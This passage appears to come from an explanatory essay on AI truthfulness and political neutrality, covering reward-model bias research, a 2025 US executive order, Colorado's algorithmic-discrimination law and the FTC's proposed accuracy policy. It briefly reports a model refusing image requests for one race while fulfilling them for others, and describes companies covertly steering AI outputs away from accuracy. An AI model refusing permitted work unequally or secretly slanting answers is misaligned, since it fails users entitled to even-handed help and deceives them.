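The lean doesn't show that the left is right more often. Whether a government should subsidise health care is partly a question of values, so facts alone can't settle it. On climate, the left-leaning statements may have been closer to the scientific consensus. The reward models may also have learned to prefer a style, such as a textbook's, that one side's statements happened to share. Fulay and colleagues looked for political content and stylistic cues in the training data, but these didn't fully explain the lean. The largest models they trained themselves had about 7 billion parameters, and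 another language model wrote the political statements, so the result may not apply to current assistants or to what real politicians say.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model the same request from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's position, and checks whether it helps both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce uneven treatment. But two equally good essays can contain the same number of false claims, so a high score isn't evidence of truthfulness.

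"Neutral" can mean agreeing with each side equally often, or holding each side's claims to the same standard of evidence. Suppose one party claims that unemployment rose last year, the other claims that it fell, and the official figures show that it fell. A model that agreed with each party half the time would be neutral in the first sense but wrong half the time. To be neutral in the second sense, it would have to check both claims against the figures, and its answer would be that the first party was mistaken.

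### The American dispute over "truthful outputs"

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the language models that the US government buys to be both truthful and neutral. Under its "truth-seeking" principle, models must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under its "ideological neutrality" principle, developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

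The order applies only to federal purchases. Vendors may be able to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor hasn't complied, the vendor pays for removing the model.

The order gives three examples of ideology displacing truth, but only the first is clearly about truth. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which made its pictures false. Another refused to create images celebrating the achievements of white people but created them for other races, which is unequal treatment that an ordinary fairness test would catch. The third example is a model's answer that nobody should "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. That is a moral judgment, so a fact-checker couldn't mark it false,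 even though most people would find it absurd.

The two principles can also conflict. The order counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it treats as an ideology. But researchers can test whether employers in an industry favour white applicants over equally qualified Black ones, and a truthful model should report what they find. The neutrality principle forbids manipulating answers in favour of a dogma, so it needn't prevent the model from reporting such findings. A cautious vendor might still find it safer to have the model avoid the subject.

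A second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), extended the dispute to state law that December. It singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", claiming it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws.

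Colorado's law was narrower than that description suggests. An amended version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" from the use of an AI system. The original law was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect. Colorado replaced it weeks before that date with a scaled-back law, SB 26-189, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

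On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC released its proposed statement. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the commissioners approved it by two votes to none, and it takes direct aim at Colorado's revised law. The FTC's argument is roughly as follows:

1. Consumers expect an AI system to give them accurate answers.
2. A company that secretly steers the system towards some other goal therefore deceives them.
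3. This remains true if the company does so to comply with a state law.
4. Federal law forbids deception, so it overrides a state law that requires it.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that errors caused by the limits of the technology, such as hallucinations, generally don't raise the same concerns for the FTC. The Gemini images would fit the theory better than an invented birthday, because Google had adjusted the system on purpose. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a company can avoid the charge by disclosing, repeatedly and conspicuously, that its system puts other goals ahead of what users would expect. A system could then legally give slanted answers as long as the company was open about it, so the policy is more a rule about the company's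 honesty than about the truth of its model's outputs.

Consumer and privacy groups oppose the proposal. EPIC's *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment* (2026) calls it false to suggest that a company may be deceiving consumers by obeying a state AI law. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that more than a decade of research contradicts the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

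A loan decision shows how each side could be right. Suppose a model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and a bank lends to everyone above 80%. In one group 60 of 100 applicants qualify, and in another 40 of 100 do. If the estimates are well calibrated for both groups, a law that forced the developer to raise the second group's figures until 60 qualified would make those figures false, which is the federal government's worry. But suppose the model had learned from loan officers who rejected reliable applicants from the second group. Its estimates for that group might then be too low, and correcting the estimates would make the system both fairer and more accurate, as the NCLC argues.

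The bank could also change who gets a loan without changing its estimates, for instance by lending to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 70%. Using a lower threshold for only one group might itself be illegal discrimination. A law about decisions needn't require false outputs, but some developers might respond to it by adjusting the outputs because that is easier.

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) raises another problem with the phrase "truthful outputs". It argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Pretraining rewards likely text, and every later stage moves a model towards something a developer has chosen, so there is no original, truthful version for a state law to alter. The FTC can reply that it doesn't need one, since it compares what consumers expect with what they get. But that comparison works better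 for factual questions than for the decisions Colorado regulates. A hiring recommendation depends partly on what the employer is looking for, so there may be no accurate answer.

The FTC took comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until 31 July. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the document as guidance rather than a rule, so even a final version wouldn't override Colorado's law by itself. A court would have to decide whether complying with that law deceives anyone.
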